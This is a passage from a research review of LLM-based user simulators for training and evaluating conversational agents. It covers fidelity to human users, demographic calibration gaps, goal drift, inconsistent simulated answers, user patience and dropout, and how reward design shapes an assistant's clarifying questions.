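| Error reaction (D4) | – | 73.6 | 50.1 |
| Calibration error (ECE) | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
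| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the simulator less polite and reduced front-loading, yet the index fell by 6.3 points. The drop in D4 accounts for 3.9 points and the worse calibration for 1.8. Rare features have a large influence on D4. Emotional language fell from 1.3% of turns to 0.7%, which can be a difference of only a few turns in 50 conversations. Under the Dice formula, that lowers the feature's score by about 30 points and the whole index by about 1.7. A designer who mainly wants a customer that leaves something to ask about could reasonably give more weight to the improvement in front-loading. The rise in calibration error is harder to dismiss, because it means the agent's success with the simulator moved further from its success with people.

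*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026), by another team, later applied the index to other simulated behaviours, using the same human conversations as the reference. A behaviour labelled "Fragment" raised the index from 67.5 to 72.0 on airline tasks and from 72.0 to 79.6 on retail tasks. One labelled "Emotional" lowered it to 60.2 and 66.6. Making a simulated customer more emotional can therefore make it less like the human participants, who seldom expressed emotion in words.

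A simulator can also match people's averages and still judge the agent poorly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, instructed some simulated users to favour one agent, excuse its errors and give it warmer feedback. They then set a cut-off on each measure so that 5% of the biased groups of users passed. With the measures from the Sim2Real study, only 10% of the unbiased groups passed, compared with 98% for the measure they propose. They designed both the test and the measure that did best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

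### Which people the simulator resembles

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simulated customer represents some groups of people better than others. They first ran each of τ-Bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. Each participant took the customer's role in four of these tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The American groups were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. The groups from India, Kenya and Nigeria were aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 people.

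The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with American participants and 50.0% of those with the simulator. The simulator's figure is 50.0% because equal numbers of tasks were chosen at simulated success rates of 0%, 20% and so on up to 100%, so comparing results at each level of difficulty is more informative. Tasks that always failed with the simulator succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks that succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The average gap across levels, weighted by the number of conversations, was 15.1 percentage points.

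Some of this gap is probably chance. A task that failed in all five runs might succeed in a sixth with the same simulator. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the simulator with an instruction to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. The new instruction may have caused some of these moves, but with five runs per task, chance alone would probably produce several.

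The researchers compared every group with the same simulator runs, so random variation in those runs can't explain the differences between the groups.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |

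The gap in success rates between speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and African American Vernacular English (AAVE) remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where SAE speakers succeeded 52.1% of the time and AAVE speakers 33.4%, although this age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. On these tasks, the simulator's overall success rate was about right for SAE speakers but more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers. An assistant tuned to such a simulator could improve on the benchmark without improving for AAVE speakers.

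The simulator was too polite here as well, with polite phrases in 39.2% of its turns compared with 19.9% of people's. It asked questions in 18.8% of its turns, about twice as often as people did. But its turns averaged 13.4 words, within the range of 11.2 to 14.8 for the human groups.

Changing the simulator's prompt reduced the calibration error for some groups and raised it for others. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya.

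The choice of model for the simulated customer also affects the agent's success rate. On the full set of retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. *HAS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar test on 60 other tasks, where the success rate of a GPT-4.1 agent ranged from 26.7% to 40.0% across four simulators. These gaps are larger than many of the improvements that researchers report for trained assistants.

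### Participants with nothing at stake

The participants in these two studies, most of them paid crowd workers, were following instructions and had no real air purifier to return. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) criticizes earlier work for measuring the gap against such role-players, and uses real purchase outcomes instead. Someone with a real problem may care more about the result, and may also give up sooner. *ConvApparel*, a set of 4,146 clothes-shopping conversations that Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe for Google Research, deliberately includes bad shopping assistants as well as good ones. Even a simulator told to quit if it became too annoyed did not behave like the shoppers.

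*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from people who had their own reasons to talk to an AI. Huang picked 1,777 points at which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, then compared the user's next message with a simulator's. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, as the simulated user, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

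This simulator was therefore less agreeable than people on average. It objected mostly when the assistant was wrong. It pushed back on 21% of the challenges that a judge model considered correct and 49% of those it considered incorrect, while real users pushed back on 19% and 24%. It even disputed opinions it was supposed to hold when they were false and the assistant endorsed them. Two other simulators, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as people did, though they pushed back far more often. Language models did all the labelling, and the judge of correctness came from the same family as GPT-6 Luna, so part of the effect may come from two related models agreeing about facts. In a smaller check with a judge from another family, the simulator still reacted more strongly to errors than people did, but the difference was smaller.

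A simulator's tendency to correct errors could affect how an assistant learns to ask questions. Suppose the assistant guesses the departure airport instead of asking, and says, "I'll look for flights from Leeds, then." If the simulator reliably objects to wrong guesses, guessing works almost as well as asking. A distracted traveller might not correct the mistake. Huang did not test such guesses, so this effect is only a possibility.

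### What the comparisons measure about clarifying questions

According to Suh and colleagues, most work that trains assistants with simulated users, including work on clarifying questions, relies on role-playing models. Both τ-Bench studies tested such models, but only some of their measurements concern how the models answer an assistant's questions.

The index's clarification score counts how often the customer asks for an explanation, pushes back or sounds unsure, not how it answers the agent's questions. GPT-5-mini had the best score, 83.1, but that doesn't show whether it answers a question about dates as a person would. The survey is more relevant because it asked participants whether the agent had asked too many or too few clarifying questions, how much effort the answers took, and how smooth this part of the conversation was. However, the index averages these ratings with the others,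 so a simulator that doesn't mind needless questions can still score well overall if it does well on other measures.

Failed conversations offer more direct evidence. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failures with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who had caused each one. With the simulator, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of cases and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. The researchers attribute the human failures to ambiguity, misunderstandings and instructions that people followed only in part. A clarifying question could have caught some of these problems, such as a request that left out one of two items. An assistant that practises with a simulator encounters fewer such problems, so it has fewer chances to learn that these questions are worth asking.

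Both studies probably understate how often people can't answer a question, because the participants had written instructions that contained their goal and most of the details, and could look up an answer when the agent asked. The traveller to Lisbon has no such instructions, and if he has never considered flying on a Tuesday, he has to decide whether he would before he can reply.

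## Simulators that give wrong, invented or changing answers

A simulated traveller can usually look up the answer in its prompt but may still get it wrong. In the flight example, this could happen in four ways, each with a different effect on training.

| Fault | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Asked about the airport, the simulator says "Leeds" instead of "Manchester" | A useful question loses reward |
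| Invention | Asked about seats, which its intent does not mention, it says "aisle, please" | A pointless question looks productive |
| Drift | Several turns later, it accepts a £190 fare despite its £150 limit | The assistant makes the wrong booking after asking the right questions |
| Variation between runs | It accepts Tuesday in one attempt and refuses it in the next | Identical questions earn different rewards |

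How much harm an invented answer does depends on the reward. A question about seats still gets no reward from a list of checks drawn from the intent, because seats aren't on the list, but Kong and colleagues' information gain would reward it.

Variation between runs adds noise, because the algorithm compares several attempts at the same request. Suppose four attempts each ask which airport to use, and the simulator answers correctly 80% of the time. The chance that at least one attempt gets a wrong answer is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and that attempt then loses credit even though its question was as good as the others. When Seshadri and colleagues ran τ-Bench's retail tasks three times with each of four simulators, the standard deviation of the success rate was between 1.2 and 3.5 points. Some of that variation came from the agent, whose behaviour also differs between runs.

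### Early work on search

Simulated answers contained both contradictions and inventions in early work on search engines that ask what a query means. If a person types "Tell me about defender", the system asks whether they mean the television series. In *An In-depth Investigation of User Response Simulation for Conversational Search*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) used answers written by crowd workers to train T5, a small text-generating model, to answer such questions from a stated intent. The researchers read the 360 simulated answers (27.9% of their development set) whose wording least resembled the human answers.

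In 122 of these, T5 gave the wrong type of answer, such as "no" when the intent required "yes". One simulated user who wanted websites for antique appraisals said "No" when asked "Do you need an antique appraised?" These cases make up about 9% of the whole development set, and the answers the researchers did not read may include more. Another 37 questions asked for something the intent did not contain, such as a favourite type of PlayStation game.

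The researchers then used a model already trained on question answering and added a classifier that chose the answer type before the model wrote the answer. This reduced the wrong types among the low-scoring answers to about 38.

GPT-4 was better at choosing the type of answer but answered too readily. In one case, the user wanted the sports section of a Milwaukee newspaper, and the system asked which medium they preferred for the newspaper. The crowd worker wrote, "I don't understand." GPT-4 replied that either a physical or a digital format would work, though the intent didn't mention format. Wang, Xu and colleagues warn that a search system could learn from such replies that the quality of its questions doesn't matter.

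### Losing track of the goal

In τ-Bench and similar tests, the simulator has to keep to a goal for a whole conversation. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, studied how often it fails to do so. They first read roughly 50 conversations in which two small models played the user. Of the failures, 33% were confusions, such as asking to return two items when the goal was to return one and exchange the other. Another 23% were contradictions. For example, one simulated customer made up credit card details when its instructions said it didn't have them. In the other failures, the simulator ended the conversation at the wrong time (21%), ran out of turns (12%) or focused too much on one part of the goal and neglected the rest (11%).

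To measure this at a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-4o split each goal into parts of five kinds: facts about the user (the profile), rules of behaviour (the policy), tasks, requirements and preferences. A second model updates the status of every part after each turn. Profile and policy items start aligned, and a single lapse makes them permanently misaligned. A preference starts misaligned and becomes aligned once the simulator expresses it. Tasks and requirements count as successes if the simulator completes them, or makes a sufficient attempt and fails for reasons outside its control.

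The five models tested had average failure rates of roughly 10% to 40%, depending on the model and the test set. Many of these failures concerned policy, so the rates don't measure how often the models gave wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the five, followed 31% to 66% of its policy items but succeeded on about 98% or more of tasks and requirements.

The correction has three stages. The first shows the simulator the current status of its goal before each reply. The second trains a small model on 1,000 conversations that Llama-3.3-70B produced with this status shown, including its reasoning about what remained to be done. The third uses reinforcement learning, giving a reply 0.5 points for each of the five types of goal component it respects. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest test set, 150 goals about travel and restaurant bookings. The last column shows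 how often human annotators agreed with the goal-tracking model on a separate sample of 30 conversations.

| Part of the goal | Success before | Success after all stages | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 73.6% | 59.0% | 91.7% |
| Policy | 35.0% | 44.0% | 72.7% |
| Tasks | 86.1% | 99.7% | 91.1% |
| Requirements | 89.0% | 99.8% | 81.3% |
| Preferences | 80.9% | 97.8% | 88.7% |
| Average | 72.9% | 80.0% | 85.7% |

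The corrected simulator finished nearly all its tasks but contradicted its profile more often. Simulators did worst in policy, where the tracking was also least reliable. Qwen-2.5-7B had the largest average gain on the same test set, 14.1 points, but gained only 1.2 points on retail tasks.

The tracking counts a preference as aligned once the simulator states it, so a simulator that volunteers all its preferences scores well. The third stage may therefore train the simulator to reveal preferences without being asked, which is a drawback for work on clarifying questions. An invented preference for an aisle seat would also pass unless it conflicted with the goal.

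*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from a team with a competing method, found less benefit. It compared simulators that tracked their goals in this way with plain ones, using six models on three sets of tasks. The tracking simulators scored worse on the paper's own measure of faithful behaviour in 14 of the 18 comparisons. In retail conversations, tracking reduced broken constraints from 44.8% to 39.3% but raised invented information from 16.1% to 25.2%. Training worked better than tracking alone. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the goal-tracking reward beat its untrained version on all three sets, though ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better.

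Their own simulator uses an agenda stack, as older rule-based systems did. A language model adds, removes or changes items on the stack, then writes a reply that fits it. In retail conversations, this reduced broken constraints to 21.7% and inventions to 11.5%. The same model played the agent and judged the simulators, so it would be useful to check these results with a judge from another model family.

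The assistant's wording can also affect how well a simulator follows its instructions. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave simulators 500 sets of travel instructions with 11 to 38 steps, such as trying five taxi models in order until one was available. Qwen3-235B followed the whole set correctly in 62.8% of cases when the assistant reported only which task had succeeded or failed, and in 92.8% when the assistant also restated the details of each attempt. If a training simulator depends on such reminders, the assistant could learn to repeat details that a real customer would remember.

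Having the simulator keep notes and reason about them nearly removed this dependence, with success rates of 96.0% and 94.2% for the two styles. But the method lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 25.2% to 16.8%. It also depended on what the notes included. When one version listed the options tried and remaining but left out whether the last attempt had worked, the simulator booked a taxi and then kept asking for the other taxi models in about half the runs.

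Simulators can make far fewer errors when they mainly have to answer an agent's questions than they do in long, demanding workflows. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools and can ask the user for help, reports a manual review of 312 simulated replies. The reviewers judged whether a person with the same information would have responded similarly, and found four incorrect replies (1.3%).

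### How wrong answers discourage questions

A study of financial question answering tested what happens when a less accurate simulator provides the training. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant with a method called CIGAsk. In their example, the user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. The simulator knows that the user means 2019, and the assistant may ask up to three questions before it answers. Leaving aside a penalty for malformed questions, the reward for an attempt with one question is

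R = F1 + 0.3 × IG + B

F1 measures the word overlap between the assistant's final answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. IG, an information gain similar to that of Deng and colleagues, is the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer after the simulator replies. A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities, so the measure does not shift as the assistant learns. The researchers limit IG to between −0.5 and 2. The bonus B depends on whether the dataset labels the user's question as ambiguous. It is +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, −0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous question or for asking about a clear one, and 0 for answering a clear one directly.

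The main experiments used GPT-4o as the simulator. The researchers then repeated the training with two smaller models in its place.

| Simulator | F1 | F1 where the assistant asked | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .795 | .768 | .873 | .260 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .783 | .752 | .856 | .220 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | .677 | .536 | .462 | .130 |

The fourth column gives the share of ambiguous questions on which the assistant asked for clarification at least once. With the 3B simulator, this share fell by almost half, even though the bonus still rewarded asking. This is better evidence than the fall in F1 that the assistant learned to ask less often. Wrong replies during the test would also lower F1, but they can't affect whether the assistant asks a first question, because it decides that before it sees any reply.

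Li, Wu and Meng also checked the simulators' replies in eight ambiguous cases. The 7B model's reply matched the hidden intent in all eight, and the 3B model's in one. When the hidden intent was selling and administrative expenses, for example, the 3B model's reply was "Research and development". When the intent was the first to the second quarter, its reply was "Fiscal Year 2019", which is also a sample reply in the simulator's instructions, so the model may have copied it.

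With only eight cases, the exact 95% confidence intervals are wide, though they don't overlap. They run from 63% to 100% for the 7B model and from 0.3% to 53% for the 3B model. Each simulator also had only one training run, so the small differences between GPT-4o and the 7B model may be chance.

A simplified calculation shows how unreliable answers can teach an assistant to stop asking. Suppose a useful question earns +1 if the reply agrees with the hidden intent and −0.5 if it does not, while asking nothing earns 0. If the simulator's replies are consistent with the intent with probability c, the expected reward for asking is

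c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−0.5) = 1.5c − 0.5

This average reward is zero at c = 1/3. Below that, the assistant learns not to ask, however good its question. At the audit's rate of one in eight, the question would earn −0.31 on average. In general, the break-even point is L / (G + L), where G is the gain from a consistent reply and L is the loss from an inconsistent one. With the largest gain and loss CIGAsk allows, +2 and −0.5, a question would break even at c = 1/5. The assistant trained with the 3B simulator still asked for clarification on 46.2% of ambiguous questions, possibly because the bonus for doing so does not depend on the reply.

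If the simulator is less accurate on some subjects than on others, the assistant could learn not to ask about the unreliable ones, even if real users could answer those questions easily. For example, it might ask about dates but not about types of expense.

### People also forget and change their minds

A simulator that never makes a mistake isn't faithful either. In an online study for *Learning to Ask* (2024), 26 crowd workers answered a shopping system's questions about products it was trying to identify. They were right 77% of the time, unsure 11% and wrong 12%. In a similar study in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), the figures were 95%, 3.5% and 1.5%, so there is no single human error rate for a simulator to copy.

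At these rates, asking would still be worthwhile. If an unsure answer earns 0 in the calculation above, a useful question to the less accurate group earns 0.77 − 0.06 = 0.71 on average. But with a 12% chance of a wrong answer, it is also worth confirming the important details before an expensive booking, and training on perfect answers doesn't reward an assistant for doing this.

People also revise their goals. Zhou and colleagues describe a real user who accepted a Colombian female voice while setting up a voice assistant, then had problems with it and asked for a Mexican voice and faster speech. The simulated version of this user requested the final choice the first time voices came up, so an assistant that practised on it would not learn to cope with the change. Teja and colleagues acknowledge that their workflows do not allow for such changes, so a simulated user who went back to a finished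 task would fail.

Designers can look for a cause in the conversation to tell a simulator's error from human variation. The voice-assistant user had a reason to switch, but nothing in the conversation explains the 3B model's "Research and development". Designers can also ask a simulator the same question many times from the same point in a conversation. If the intent contains the answer, conflicting replies are errors, unless the prompt asks for a forgetful user. If it doesn't, different runs may reasonably produce different preferences, but each run should stick to the preference it gave.

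Comparing a simulator's wording with a person's is a poor way to test its answers. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that at least 45% of the answers that scored low on this comparison were reasonable. They often scored low because one answer was just "No" and the other added an explanation.

A better comparison gives people and simulators the same task. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), participants read a product description, which then disappeared, and answered the system's questions from memory. The researchers compared how well the system performed with these answers and with answers that matched the description. The same procedure with a simulator would show whether it makes mistakes as often as people do, and on the same questions.

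Designers who want human-like mistakes could then add them deliberately, at a measured rate that varies between simulated users, and record each one. When a simulated user changes their mind rather than making a mistake, the scoring has to change too. If the traveller decides he would rather leave from Leeds but the check still requires Manchester, the assistant loses reward for booking the flight he now wants.

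## Simulators that never tire of questions

Unlike people, a prompted simulator does not get tired of answering questions, because a language model computes each reply afresh from its prompt and the conversation so far. M R and colleagues' prompt asks the simulator for truthful answers in one or two short sentences. The simulator can see the earlier questions, but the prompt does not tell it to treat the tenth differently from the first. In 2020, *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* criticised most tests with simulated users for assuming that people would answer as many questions as the system asked.

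Answering questions takes a real user time, and the user may get irritated, give only half of what the assistant needs, or leave. A reward that scores only the final result includes none of this. Some designers add a penalty by hand. Wu and colleagues penalize the amount of text, and Zhang and colleagues penalize each question, but their simulators still answer everything.

Telling the simulator's model to act impatient has little effect. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song et al., 2025) compared two simulators on booking tasks from MultiWOZ, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. When the prompt alone described an impatient user who writes incomplete messages, the agent succeeded on 92.4% of tasks, compared with 93.5% with a cooperative user. When separate program components produced the same two behaviours, the agent's success rate fell from 92.7% to 80.1%.

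### What abandonment does to the best number of questions

Suppose the assistant books the right flight to Lisbon 40% of the time without asking anything, and each answer halves the chance of a mistake. Its success rate after n answered questions is

S(n) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.5ⁿ

If a simulator answers every question, each additional question raises the success rate, though the tenth adds only 0.06 percentage points. Suppose instead the user loses patience with probability d at each question. If he closes the window and the booking fails, the expected success rate with n questions is (1 − d)ⁿ × S(n). If he says "just book it", the assistant still acts on the answers it has.

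| Questions planned | Nobody loses patience | 10% leave at each question | 20% leave at each question | 10% say "just book it" at each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 63.0% | 56.0% | 67.0% |
| 2 | 85.0% | 68.9% | 54.4% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 92.5% | 67.4% | 47.4% | 84.6% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 63.1% | 39.4% | 87.1% |

The best number of questions is two with 10% dropout and one with 20%. In the last column, the success rate keeps rising towards 89% as the assistant asks more questions, so no number is best. A simulated user who cuts off the questions but still accepts the booking therefore gives the assistant a reason to ask the most useful question first, but not to ask fewer questions.

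### How many questions people answer

In the 2020 study, people answered a shopping system's questions from memory with "yes", "no" or "not sure". The system showed its 16 best guesses after each answer, and participants could stop at any time. In one version, the system corrected participants' mistakes without telling them, and 53 people answered an average of 11.4 questions per product, with a median of 7. In the other version, the system used the answers as given, and 48 people answered an average of 21, with a median of 14.

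The second group was probably no more patient. Their mistakes confused the system, so they had to answer more questions to reach the product, and they liked it less.

| | Mistakes corrected | Answers used as given |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
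| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |
| Would use such a system again | 61% | 40% |

These figures give a rough dropout rate if we count the people who were tired or annoyed by irrelevant questions as dropouts. Dividing their share by the average number of questions gives about 2% per question in the first version (0.21 / 11.4) and 3% in the second (0.56 / 21). This assumes that the reason each person gave at the end applied to all their searches. At either rate, the best number of questions in the flight example would be four. But these questions were easy, taking about seven seconds each to answer.

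Answers take longer when people have to compose them. In the human trial by M R and colleagues, participants described a photograph to the assistant and then typed answers to up to 15 of its questions. They answered a median of three questions per round, and each additional answer added about 46 seconds. They answered fewer questions from the trained assistant than from the untrained one (2.8 against 4.9 on average). M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. If so, a low count can mean that the user was satisfied, so the count alone is a poor measure of patience.

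### Good and bad questions in web search

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues varied the quality of the clarifying questions shown in a web search engine. The 89 participants did tasks such as gathering information about Bellevue, Washington, for a holiday. Some saw a question above the results, with up to five answers to click. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", while a bad one asked what the participant would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. Participants clicked an answer to 151 of the 239 good questions and 76 of the 297 bad ones.

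| Questions during the search | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Rated as helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% |
| Bad, then bad | 2.97 | 48% |
| Bad, then good | 3.04 | 56% |
| Good, then bad | 3.28 | 64% |
| Good, then good | 3.33 | 65% |

Satisfaction was lower with bad questions than with none, and with two good questions it only matched the level with none. The order may matter, since searches that began with a bad question scored lower even when a good one followed. Ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of about 1.2, and one search could count towards several rows, so the smaller differences may be chance. Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023), in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, found a clearer benefit from good questions, which improved both search performance and satisfaction. Middling questions did harm, as bad ones did, and they conclude that asking nothing may be better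 than asking such questions.

Search only partly resembles delegation. As *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out, a web searcher can skip a clarifying question and go to the results, which may be impossible when the system communicates only by speech. An agent booking a flight is closer to the spoken case, because it often waits for the answer before continuing. The traveller can't scroll past an irrelevant question, so it probably annoys him more. A useful question is also worth more to him, because a wrong flight costs money, while a searcher can fix poor results by typing a new query. The finding that relevance affects people's tolerance probably applies to delegation too, but the number of questions they will accept may differ.

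### Training with patient and impatient users

M R and colleagues tested whether practising on an impatient simulator makes an assistant better with impatient users. Their patient simulator answers every question. For the impatient one, the program draws a number p, the number of questions it will answer, from

Pr(p ≤ b) = (b / B)^1.5

where B is the number of questions the assistant may ask and b runs from 1 to B. With four questions about the flight, the simulator would answer only one in 12.5% of cases, two in 22.9%, three in 29.6% and all four in 35.0%. The chance of stopping thus grows as the conversation continues. The researchers chose the exponent by judgement and did not fit it to human data.

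The two simulators differ only in when they stop. The impatient one never becomes curt, and its last answer is generated from the same prompt as its first. When it stops, the assistant writes the image description from what it has learned so far and receives the usual reward, as in the "just book it" column above.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with each simulator. During training, the assistant had to keep asking until it had asked one question per hidden detail or the user stopped. The researchers then tested both assistants and the untrained model on 78 new requests with each kind of user. In the fixed condition, the limit was again one question per hidden detail. In the open condition, the assistant decided before each question whether to ask another, and could ask up to two per hidden detail. The table shows the share of hidden details in the final description. Values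 marked "about" follow from the differences that M R and colleagues report.

| Assistant | Patient user, fixed | Impatient user, fixed | Patient user, open | Impatient user, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.7% | about 28% | about 12% | about 13% |
| Trained with the patient user | 78.2% | 69.1% | about 70% | 61.9% |
| Trained with the impatient user | 76.4% | 65.9% | about 63% | 57.7% |

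Both trained assistants did far better than the untrained model with either user. The one trained with the patient user scored higher than the other in all four conditions, including the two with impatient users. Its lead in those two was three or four points, which is too small to show that training with the patient user is better, since each assistant was trained only once. There is also no sign that training with impatient users helped. M R and colleagues used only the patient-trained assistant in their human trial.

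The design may explain this. When the user stops answering, the assistant can't find out more but keeps the reward it has already earned, so all it can newly learn is to ask its best questions first. Assistants trained with the patient user may already do that. The impatient simulator also answered fewer questions in each conversation, which gave the assistant less to learn from.

The assistant had no choice about how many questions to ask in either training run, so neither run taught it when to stop. When it was given the choice with a patient user, the assistant trained with a patient user asked 1.9 fewer questions than in the fixed condition, and the one trained with an impatient user asked 4.8 fewer, out of an average of about 8.6. Both recovered fewer details as a result. Stopping early could only lose reward with a simulated user who would have answered everything, though it might have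 been the right decision with a person.

The reward also didn't account for the effort of reading the questions. An audit of the simulator's answers found that the trained assistants recovered details mostly by asking about the right subjects. However, their questions in the fixed condition were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's. The simulator's patience is measured in number of questions, so a long question uses up no more of it than a short one.

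### Users who get angry but stay

Shim and colleagues built simulated users that can lose their temper, write incomplete messages, make small talk or ask for services the agent can't provide. Two events raise the probability of an outburst. Either the agent reports that it has failed, or the user has supplied all the required information and the agent still hasn't finished the task. The outburst may be abuse, a threat or a demand to hurry up, and after the first one the user stays cynical for the rest of the conversation.

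The agent can ask this simulated user for one missing detail after another without angering him, but once it has them all, even a sensible "Shall I book this flight?" may provoke an outburst. An assistant trained with this simulator could learn to skip confirmations while still asking too many questions at the start. Even when angry, the user doesn't leave early, because one component of the program makes sure he conveys every detail of his goal and another stops him from ending the conversation too soon.

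Impatient users affected some agents more than others. On the MultiWOZ bookings, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell from 92.7% to 90.7% with impatient users, while Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.6% to 47.5%. GPT-4.1-nano did slightly better with impatient users than with cooperative ones. On ColBench, GPT-4.1-mini dropped from 50.3 to 45.4. All the agents in the main tests apologised much more often to impatient users. These apologies used up some of the 30 steps allowed in each conversation and caused further delay, which could make the user angry again.

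Incomplete messages test clarifying questions more directly. The simulated user might write "Book train, 2" or accidentally send "I want to res". With such users, the success rate of Qwen3-30B, another open model, fell from 48.3% to 26.1% on MultiWOZ but rose slightly on τ-Bench, from 27.9% to 30.1%. Shim and colleagues suspect that the results differ because τ-Bench gives the agent the tools' documentation at the start, while MultiWOZ agents have to look it up. On MultiWOZ, agents more often made up the names of inputs that the booking tools needed. The program keeps track of any information lost when a message is cut off and has the user supply it later, so an agent that never asks will still get it. A real traveller might not supply it, assuming that he had already done so.

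Training with difficult simulated users helped somewhat. Shim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on GPT-4.1-mini's successful conversations. With only cooperative users in the training data, the model succeeded in 85.1% of tasks with impatient users and 73.0% with users who wrote incomplete messages. When the data included equal shares of the four difficult behaviours, these figures rose to 89.6% and 78.4%. Success with cooperative users also rose, from 91.6% to 93.5%, so part of the improvement may not be specific to difficult users.

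Nine human judges preferred this simulator's impatient behaviour to that of the prompt-only simulator in 83.3% of comparisons. They chose between two simulators, so the result doesn't show how often real customers lose their temper or what they do next.

### A price per question or a chance of leaving

Designers who want the assistant to ask less can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each question, or they can let the simulated user drop out. In the flight example, asking two questions is best with either a penalty of 0.1 or a 10% dropout rate, and asking one is best with either a penalty of 0.2 or a 20% dropout rate.

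They don't agree in general. With a fixed penalty, another question is worthwhile if S(n+1) − S(n) is greater than c. With dropout, it is worthwhile if (1 − d) × S(n+1) is greater than S(n), which is the same as

S(n+1) − S(n) > d × S(n+1)

So dropout works like a penalty proportional to the success rate the assistant could reach. When that rate is close to 1, a penalty of 0.1 and a dropout rate of 10% are nearly the same. On a hard request, they can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a question would raise the success rate from 0.05 to 0.13. With 10% dropout, asking gives an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.13 = 0.117, which is better than the 0.05 from guessing. With a penalty of 0.1, asking gives only 0.13 − 0.1 = 0.03, so the assistant learns to guess on the requests where it knows least.

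Designers can also measure dropout in records of real conversations, while the size of a penalty depends on how much task success they think a question is worth. But a dropout model ignores the annoyance of people who stay. If the traveller answers four needless questions and gets the right flight, the conversation counts as a complete success. Adding a small penalty for each question would account for that annoyance.

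Random dropout adds noise to training, as inconsistent answers do. M R and colleagues reduce this noise by drawing the user's patience at random once and using it for all 32 attempts at a request. A designer could instead skip the random draw and multiply each attempt's success score by (1 − d)ⁿ, which has the same effect on average.

Under a constant rate or a constant penalty, a question about the airport counts the same as a question about seats, although the search studies suggest that people react differently to the two. M R and colleagues propose making the simulator's patience depend on how much important information is still missing. The training program has access to this, but a real traveller doesn't know it. If he hasn't realised that flexible dates could save him money, a question about them may seem irrelevant, and he may leave just when the assistant is asking something useful.

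## How training turns a simulator's quirks into a questioning strategy

A prompted simulator has the same habits in every conversation. It usually stays the same while the assistant trains, as in *MIMESIS*, where training changes only what the assistant says. The assistant can therefore learn which questions get replies that raise its reward from that simulator.

### One group of four questions

Many of these systems train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a variant of it. Besides subtracting the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, GRPO divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives attempt k its advantage:

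A_k = (R_k − mean) / SD

A positive advantage reinforces an attempt and a negative one discourages it.

Suppose the assistant may ask the traveller to Lisbon one question. It earns a reward of 1 if the reply reveals one of the four hidden details and 0 if not. If the question doesn't ask about anything specific, a cooperative simulator volunteers a detail anyway, while a strict one replies, "No, that's all."

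| Question | Cooperative: reward | Cooperative: advantage | Strict: reward | Strict: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there anything else you would like to add? | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
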